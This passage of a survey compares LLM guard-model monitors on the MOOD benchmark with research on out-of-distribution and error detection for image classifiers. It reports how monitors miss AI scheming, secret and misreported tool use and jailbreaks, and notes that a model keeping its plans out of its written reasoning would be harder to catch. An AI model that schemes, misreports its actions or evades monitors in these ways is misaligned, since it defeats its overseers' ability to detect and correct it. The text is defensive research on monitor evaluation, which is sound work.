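That uncertainty affects recall. The guard model's average recall rose by about five points each time the false alarm rate doubled, from 33.7% at 0.5% to 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. An error in the threshold could therefore move recall by about three points either way. Comparisons between monitors are more reliable than this suggests, because all the monitors are tested on the same 2,160 conversations and some of the error cancels. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 safe conversations.

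### What the OOD detectors added

Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two main OOD detectors. The first measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations assigns low probability to the words of a new conversation. The second measures how far the guard model's internal activations at the end of the new conversation are from its activations on the safe training conversations, using the Mahalanobis distance computed from the mean and covariance of the latter.

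The combined monitor adds the detector's score $D(x)$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the guard model's score $G(x)$:

$$C(x)=G(x)+\lambda\,D(x)$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't lower recall on the familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
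|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Misreported tool use | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
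| Average of the seven unseen types | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's main result is that recall rose from 39% to 45%. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, on which the detectors could add little. On the seven unseen types alone, the gain was slightly larger, from 31% to 39% with both detectors. The possible leak of controlling replies doesn't explain this gain, because recall still rises from 23% to 31% without that set.

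Using both detectors together added between 7 and 24 points on four of the unseen failure types and almost nothing on the other three. On insecure code and misreported tool use, the guard model caught less than 1% of the failures, so flagging conversations at random would have done better at the same false alarm rate. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works when many words in a reply are unusual, as in extreme flattery. When a model misreports its tool use, only a few words reveal the deception, and they have little effect on an average over the whole conversation.

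The gain from the Mahalanobis distance also depends on which activations are used and how they are summarised. Feng and colleagues tried six versions, using activations from either the original model or the guard model and summarising them in three ways. The version in the table averaged 44.8% over the eight sets, while the other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. They give a good reason to prefer the best version, which is that it uses the activations that guard training shaped most directly. But they compared the versions on the unseen failure sets, so those sets influenced the design even though they weren't used to choose $\lambda$.

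### The comparison with a model 20 times larger

Feng and colleagues also report that adding OOD detection improved recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The claim holds by a small margin for one of the two model families they tested. The figures are averages over all eight sets.

| Model family | Small guard model | Small guard model with both detectors | Large guard model |
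|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 32 billion parameters) | 29.3% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters) | 29.5% | 34.8% | 40.4% |

In the Qwen family, the small monitor leads mainly because it caught 43% of the scheming, while the large guard model caught 25%. Most of that difference does not come from OOD detection, since the small guard model caught 36% without a detector. The large guard model was 12 points ahead on controlling replies.

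In the Gemma family, the larger guard model clearly performed better, even though it was only about 14 times the size. Feng and colleagues suspect that their largest Gemma model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. Better training would probably widen its lead.

### Safe conversations in Swahili

An OOD detector responds to unfamiliarity, so it can catch unfamiliar failures but may also flag unfamiliar conversations that are harmless. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili. The training data contained almost no Swahili, so the translations were unfamiliar but still safe.

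| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both detectors | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, refitted with 20 Swahili conversations | 7.6% |

The 1% false alarm rate therefore applies only to familiar conversations. Suppose 1% of the safe conversations in deployment are as unfamiliar as these. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance would flag nearly all of them as well as 1% of the rest, so its overall false alarm rate would be about 2%. At a 2% false alarm rate on familiar conversations, the guard model alone reaches an average recall of 44.1%, almost the same as the combined monitor's 44.8%. A small share of safe but unfamiliar conversations could cancel the detector's advantage.

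Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the detector cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing recall. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are benign. That seems right for a language, because text in it is easy to recognise and collect. For each other kind of harmless but unusual input, such as a new file format or an obscure hobby, someone would need to notice the false alarms and supply examples. MOOD tests only one such kind of input.

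A test can reveal this problem only if it labels familiarity and safety separately. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as OOD detection, with a detector that learns from safe prompts and flags anything that departs from them. In a test covering 14 languages, one version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. But all the prompts labelled OOD were harmful, and they came from different collections than the safe ones. A detector could get the same scores by recognising which collection a prompt came from, and the test has no matching set of safe prompts in each language to rule this out.

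The same detector's results varied widely with the type of harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful items, the reverse of the usual convention for images. The false alarm rate was 2% for OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, but 59% for HarmBench, whose harmful requests look more like the ordinary instructions in the safe data.

### Holding out a source or a type of misbehaviour

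Prompt classifiers can also learn where a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some containing only attacks and others only harmless text. Simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

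Part of that drop may come from how Fomin calculated the AUROC, by pooling scores from many separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ slightly. The accuracies on individual datasets don't have this problem, and they also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets. Anyone who already has several datasets can hold one out as a check without labelling new data.

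*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for the request instead. Each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour has a benign counterpart, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising suspicious requests. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 153,581 other examples and tested it on specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of solving it. The miss rate rose from 49% to 70% after fine-tuning.

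This seems to show that training on known failures made the monitor worse at catching unknown ones, but fine-tuning also lowered its false alarm rate overall. The monitor gives yes-or-no answers, so part of the change may be that it became less ready to flag anything. MOOD avoids this ambiguity by comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports more favorable results for this kind of training, with benefits that carried over to adjacent subjects.

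*OODBench* (2026) measures how well models that take both images and text perform on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't test a detector. GPT-4o, an older model, was 93% accurate on the ID examples and 58% and 42% accurate on two OOD sets. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answer for every item as well as a membership label.

### How far the MOOD results carry over

The seven failure types are missing from the restricted training data, apart from any leaks, but the underlying models were already trained on vast amounts of text, which probably included jailbreaks and certainly included flattery. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns from its later training which behaviour counts as unsafe, and the near-zero recall on insecure code supports this. For jailbreaks, though, nobody can tell how much of the 46% recall comes from the safety data and how much from earlier training.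 The data are also public, so a future model may have been trained on MOOD itself. Testers who want comparable results will need to keep using models from before its release.

Many of the conversations are artificial, which may make some failures too easy to catch. The audit's description of scheming requires the assistant to reveal its hidden agenda and mention avoiding detection, and every scheming conversation sampled fit that description. A monitor would have much less to detect if an assistant kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

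Deployed guard models also train on many more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested whether variety helps by adding the failure sets to the training data. With Gemma 2 9B, adding examples of secret tool use raised recall on misreported tool use from 0.6% to 28%. How unfamiliar a failure is to a monitor therefore depends heavily on the monitor's other training data.

To separate the effect of variety from such resemblances, they compared one guard model trained on all six other failure sets with six guard models trained on one set each. They counted a failure as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. The single model caught more scheming than the six together (82% against 58%) but slightly fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). They conclude that variety helps with only some types of failure. However, the comparison favours the six models because each has a false alarm rate of 1%,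 so together they could raise false alarms on up to 6% of safe conversations, compared with 1% for the single model. Variety may therefore help more than the figures suggest.

For these reasons, 39% is a poor estimate of how many new failures a deployed monitor would catch. The false alarms on Swahili are more likely to recur in deployment, at least for detectors fitted to a narrow set of conversations, because they result from how the Mahalanobis distance works.

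### Labelling costs compared with images

Each training label for a guard model is a single word, safe or unsafe, so the costs of training and test labels don't differ as widely as they do for street scenes. In MOOD, language models wrote many of the conversations and supplied the safety labels for training. A failure set usually gets its label from the instructions or collection that produced it, much like a provenance label.

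Human checking would still be practical. If reading a conversation takes one minute, one person could check all 10,235 unseen failures in about 170 hours and the 85,164 safety-labelled training conversations in about 1,420 hours. By comparison, fine annotation of 5,000 street scenes takes 7,500 hours. Reading 300 of the judge's matches in the training data would take five hours and would help settle whether the controlling replies leaked.

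Subtle misbehaviour takes longer to label. Yang and colleagues accepted an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed that the model had exploited a loophole rather than failed at the task. If we assume that each verdict takes ten minutes, each accepted example requires 20 minutes of expert time, not counting time spent on rejected candidates. That is about as long as the lowest estimate for labelling every pixel of a street scene with the help of software.

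A tester who restricts the training set must also train the monitors. The experiment on variety alone took 14 additional guard models for each of six underlying models, or 84 in all. These needed no new labels, and Feng and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor.

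## Runtime safety monitors: detecting novelty or detecting errors

Feng and colleagues judged their monitors by how many unsafe conversations they caught, and used unfamiliarity only as a clue. Most of the image tests measured how well detectors caught unfamiliar inputs. That is a questionable test for a runtime monitor, which watches a neural network in use and blocks outputs it rates as unsafe. The harm comes from wrong outputs, and a network can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that researchers should test monitors on how well they detect the network's errors.

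### Inputs outside the network's scope

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$D_f=\{x: f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. The ideal monitor flags every input outside this set and none inside it, a task called out-of-model-scope detection. Retraining the network changes its scope, so it also changes which inputs the monitor should flag. An ordinary OOD test labels each input as in or out of distribution, and those labels are the same for every network.

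Detecting novelty and detecting errors conflict in two cases. When the network gets an ID input wrong, an error monitor should flag the input but an OOD detector should accept it. When the network gets an OOD input right, the error monitor should accept the input but the OOD detector should flag it. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, their network's accuracy fell by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. A detector that flagged all the brightened photographs would discard at least four correct answers for every error it stopped.

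The second conflict can't arise with new classes, because a network trained only on cats and dogs misclassifies every frog. Full-spectrum evaluation, which counts covariate-shifted images as ID, also avoids it. But it makes the first conflict worse, because the detector should then accept even the shifted images that the network misclassifies.

### Two detectors compared in four cells

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD. Some of the OOD inputs show new classes, and others show familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. The table gives invented counts for the classifier and one detector.

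| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 8,550 inputs, 405 flagged | 450 inputs, 45 flagged |
| OOD | 700 inputs, 665 flagged | 300 inputs, 285 flagged |

The detector is very good when judged by membership labels. It flags 950 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and only 450 of the 9,000 ID inputs. But it flags just 330 of the classifier's 750 errors, or 44%. A perfect OOD detector would catch even fewer, because it would flag the 300 errors on OOD inputs and none of the 450 on ID inputs.

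In the top row, a second detector flags 342 of the right outputs and 270 of the wrong ones. In the bottom row, it flags 210 of the right outputs and 240 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs flagged | 95% | 45% |
| ID inputs flagged | 5% | 6.8% |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 44% | 68% |
| Right outputs flagged | 11.6% | 6.0% |

The second detector is worse on both membership measures but better on both error measures, so a team that wanted to stop errors would pick the wrong detector if it chose by an OOD test.

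The bottom-left cell is easy to overlook, because a test that uses only new classes leaves it empty. MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations belong there.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues ran this comparison on real networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers as ID sets. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three made by brightening, blurring or pixelating the test images, and three made by adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that cause a network to fail. They used two networks for each ID set, for a total of 54 scenarios.

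They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy when the membership labels are known. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, its median detection rate for errors was below 93%. Every error it missed was on an ID image. It did worse on the altered and attacked images.

The 93% depends on how many OOD images the test contains. If all OOD inputs show new classes, $\pi$ is their share of the inputs and $e$ is the network's error rate on ID inputs, then a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

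$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)\,e}$$

With an ID error rate of 5%, it catches 95% of errors when half the inputs are OOD, 69% when 10% are, and 17% when 1% are. The objection is therefore stronger than the published figure suggests when OOD inputs are rare.

Next, they compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios. One was Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' feature vectors and flags anything outside them. It caught clearly the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting OOD inputs. The advantage of ReAct, which clips extreme feature values, was also clearer for errors than for OOD inputs.

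This is good evidence that the choice of target changes the comparison, but weaker evidence that OOD tests lead to choosing the wrong monitor. A high detection rate alone doesn't make Outside-the-Box the best choice, because a monitor that flags everything catches every error. The comparison is also uneven because Outside-the-Box needs no threshold, whereas the other five used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, which an operator without labels couldn't find.

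Thinking in terms of errors also led to a small practical improvement. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues left such images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box. Its average detection rate for errors rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its flags that were correct stayed at about 68%. Leaving these images out requires no new labels, because the training images are already labelled.

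### When a test needs the correct answers

Guérin and colleagues consider errors easy to count because public datasets come with labels. A company that tests a monitor on its own recordings may have no labels, and how much annotation it needs depends on the kind of input.

| Test input | How the tester knows that an output is wrong | New task annotation |
|---|---|---|
| New class | Every answer from the known classes is wrong | None |
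| Familiar class, labelled image altered by software | The original label still applies | None |
| Familiar class, recorded in new conditions | Someone supplies the correct answer | Needed |
| Ordinary ID input | Someone supplies the correct answer | Needed, unless a labelled test set exists |

The first row assumes one answer per image, so for a segmentation network the tester still needs a mask of the unknown object. The second row fails when the alteration is extreme. For example, Guérin and colleagues show a photograph so bright that they can't say whether it should still count as a picture of a dog.

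Most inputs to a deployed system fall in the last two rows, where membership labels no longer save time. For street scenes, the tester again needs an hour and a half per image instead of seconds. For a ten-class photograph classifier the difference is slight, because naming an object takes little longer than deciding whether it belongs to a known class.

A tester can save some of this work by showing people the network's output and asking only whether it is right. The answer is again a single yes or no, but it applies only to that output, so after engineers retrain the network, someone has to check every output that changed, whereas a full annotation works for any later network. People may also miss a small error in a street mask that looks plausible.

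### Mistakes on familiar images

In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested whether detectors respond to a classifier's mistakes as they do to unknown inputs, using 20 detectors and 396 classifiers. To produce the classifiers, they trained three kinds of network on 22 versions of the training data, some with wrong labels, using three random seeds and saving each network at two stages of training. They then measured how well each detector separated seven OOD sets from correctly classified ID images and, separately, from misclassified ones.

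The softmax score had a median AUROC of about 0.5 between misclassified ID images and OOD images, so it separated them about as well as chance. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 0.6 or more, and all four measure how unusual an image's features are.

This helps explain why OOD detection often gets worse as a classifier gets less accurate. With an error rate $e$, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

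$$\text{AUROC}=(1-e)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}+e\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.95 for correctly classified images and 0.5 for misclassified ones. Its overall AUROC is then 0.93 if the classifier's error rate is 5% and 0.77 if it is 40%, even though the AUROC for each group is the same in both cases.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the poor separation between misclassified ID images and OOD inputs an overlooked limitation. It is a limitation if the goal is to find unknown inputs. An error monitor, however, should flag both groups, so it needs to separate them from correct outputs, and an AUROC near 0.5 between the two is not a fault. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves ask whether detectors should let misclassified ID images pass.

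Wrong training labels also reduced detection. In one version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, about 9% of the labels were wrong, and the median AUROC over all detectors and networks fell by more than 5%. For most detectors, errors spread evenly over the images did more damage than the same number of real human mistakes, perhaps because human mistakes cluster on certain images and leave the network confident about the rest. Cheaper training annotation can therefore weaken the detector as well as the classifier. Membership labels are enough to measure the loss in OOD detection, but not how much of it comes from misclassified images.

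### Judging the classifier and the detector together

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objects to the same mismatch. Many papers on OOD detection set out to catch a classifier's failures but test only whether the detector recognises outliers. The paper proposes scoring the classifier and its detector as one system, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The tester ranks the classifier's outputs by confidence, computes the error rate for the most confident output, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these rates. If five outputs, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is about 0.20.

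AUROC measures only how well a method ranks errors below correct answers, while AURC also improves when a method prevents errors. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC than a variant of the softmax score that averages many runs with parts of the network switched off at random. But the variant also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

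The next table gives AURCs, in percent, for a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-100 images into broad groups or single classes, depending on the test.

| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subclasses of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Images with added noise, blur and similar faults | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
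| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the score's average includes thresholds that accept nearly everything, so it rises with the share of unknown images in the test. Within rows, the Mahalanobis distance leads only on two of the three sets with new classes. One of these leads may come partly from pretraining, because the transformer had learned from ImageNet, which contains TinyImageNet's classes. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures. Methods from OOD research led mainly on new classes that looked very different from the known ones.

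In the tests with new classes, they leave out misclassified ID images, as Hendrycks and Gimpel appear to have done. They do this deliberately to avoid rewarding a detector for accepting a mistake, and they count those mistakes in the other tests.

They also found a numerical fault that can make the softmax score look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the detector cannot rank those images against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the images and lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision nearly removes the problem.

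### Whether a classifier can recognise novelty

Guérin and colleagues think novelty is the wrong target for a monitor. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on a classifier cannot reliably detect novelty in the first place.

A classifier learns features that separate its known classes, but those features may not distinguish an unknown class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

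Another weakness of scores computed from the class probabilities is that they measure uncertainty about which known class is right. A photograph of several known objects can cause such uncertainty even though it is clearly ID, and these scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An unknown object can also cause no uncertainty. These scores had an average FPR@95 above 60% across 14 networks and several OOD sets.

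Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on feature vectors labelled ID and OOD, much like Balachandran's supervised reader. Even with these labels, the classifier confused some images from the harder OOD sets with ID images. On ImageNet-OOD, its error was above 5% with the largest of 12 networks. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier or one that also used earlier layers might do better.

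The experiment on choosing features is more convincing. Keeping only the feature directions that best distinguished a given OOD set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants. As with tuning on borrowed outliers, an engineer would have to know in advance what kinds of unfamiliar inputs the detector will meet.

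Some of their evidence would look different if the detectors were meant to catch errors. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its detectors failed to flag more than 95% of the items in a second collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may well get many of those items right, and an error monitor should accept the ones it gets right.

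Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

This describes the goal correctly, but computing the numerator requires knowing how likely each unknown input is, and nobody can sample those inputs. They accept that training on an "anything else" class has the same problem.

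They also ask engineers to decide whether to use detection at all. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, it is often better to train a network to handle them. Detection and robustness can conflict. In their tests, Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

### Where nobody can judge correctness

Error detection still can't replace novelty detection for recognizing conditions that differ from those of the test. A tester can count errors only on inputs with known answers, so the measured error rates apply only to the test conditions. In new conditions, the network may still be right, but nobody has measured how often. The error monitor's detection rate is also unknown there, because it was measured in the same tests.

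Hodge and colleagues similarly limit safety claims to the operational design domain. Inside the domain, engineers can measure a 5% error rate and allow for it, for example with a second sensor or a lower speed. They can't allow for a rate they have never measured, so they need to know when the system leaves the domain.

Some tasks have no correct answer to check against when the monitor has to act. For example, a car may have to make a planned manoeuvre before anyone can tell whether it was a good one. Jaeger and colleagues likewise accept outlier labels for anomaly detection, where there is no classification task and so no failures to count.

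In the thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), whose main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, Valentin asks whether an input is OOD if it combines familiar features in a new way and the network handles it well. Suppose the training images show one runway by day and by night but another only by day. If the network estimates the position correctly on the second runway at night, an error monitor should accept the image, but a novelty detector should flag it if the safety case covers only tested combinations. Valentin proposes withholding random combinations from training and testing on them. If the withheld images come from an annotated dataset, the tester has both membership labels and correct answers without further annotation.

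This argument supports the goal of detecting novelty, but it doesn't show that current detectors achieve it. A flag is a reason for caution, but if a detector misses more than half of some kinds of unknown input, the absence of a flag is poor evidence that the system is still inside its domain.

### What safety engineers ask of the evidence

Safety engineers present their evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues want the safety case to set measurable requirements for a detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, rather than just require "a robust OOD detector". Papers disagree about which class is positive, so each requirement should also say whether it limits misses or false alarms.

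They require independent testers to verify the model before deployment, using data that the developers didn't have during training. The OOD data used to test a detector should also be new to its developers, since a detector tuned on one source of outliers can fail on another. The engineers must also plan a response to each alert. A blurred road sign and a sign the network has never seen may call for different actions, so a single OOD score may not be enough.

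Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, turn the two targets into separate requirements. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, $D$ the operating domain that people have specified, and $C$ the set of inputs on which the network is certain. They require

$$A\subseteq D\quad\text{and}\quad A\subseteq C$$

They also want evidence that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below a set limit. A tester can check the first condition, which concerns novelty, with membership labels, but measuring the error rate requires knowing the correct answers. As with miss rates, showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent accepted inputs without an error.

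The second condition falls between the two. Cheng and colleagues don't trust the network's own confidence. They suggest checking both that the prediction is correct and that it stays the same when small random changes are made to the input. The check for stability needs no labels.

A detector that rejects every input satisfies both conditions, because the set of inputs it accepts is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. The engineers therefore also need a limit on false alarms, which the measurable requirements of Hodge and colleagues can provide.

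Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting test data by recording everything a fleet of vehicles encounters over a long period, such as a year, and making sure the recordings include natural scenes from outside the domain. A carmaker could first sell the sensors as part of a driver-assistance system, which owners use in all kinds of conditions, and restrict the domain only when it later introduces automated driving. This would provide real OOD recordings to use instead of borrowed datasets. Position, time and weather data could provide provenance labels for many of these recordings.

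Manufacturers and regulators had begun to address parts of this by the time of Valentin's thesis. In 2019, eleven automotive companies published a joint report whose principles included specifying and verifying the operational design domain. The European Union's aviation safety agency published a roadmap for artificial intelligence in 2020, followed in 2021 by initial guidance that included dataset assurance.

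Whether a detector can enforce the domain also depends on how engineers specify it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a system approved only for Munich. An image-based detector is unlikely to tell Munich from other German cities, so they recommend defining the domain by properties visible in the images, such as the weather or features of pedestrians. If a geographical limit is unavoidable, a satellite positioning receiver can enforce it without an OOD detector.
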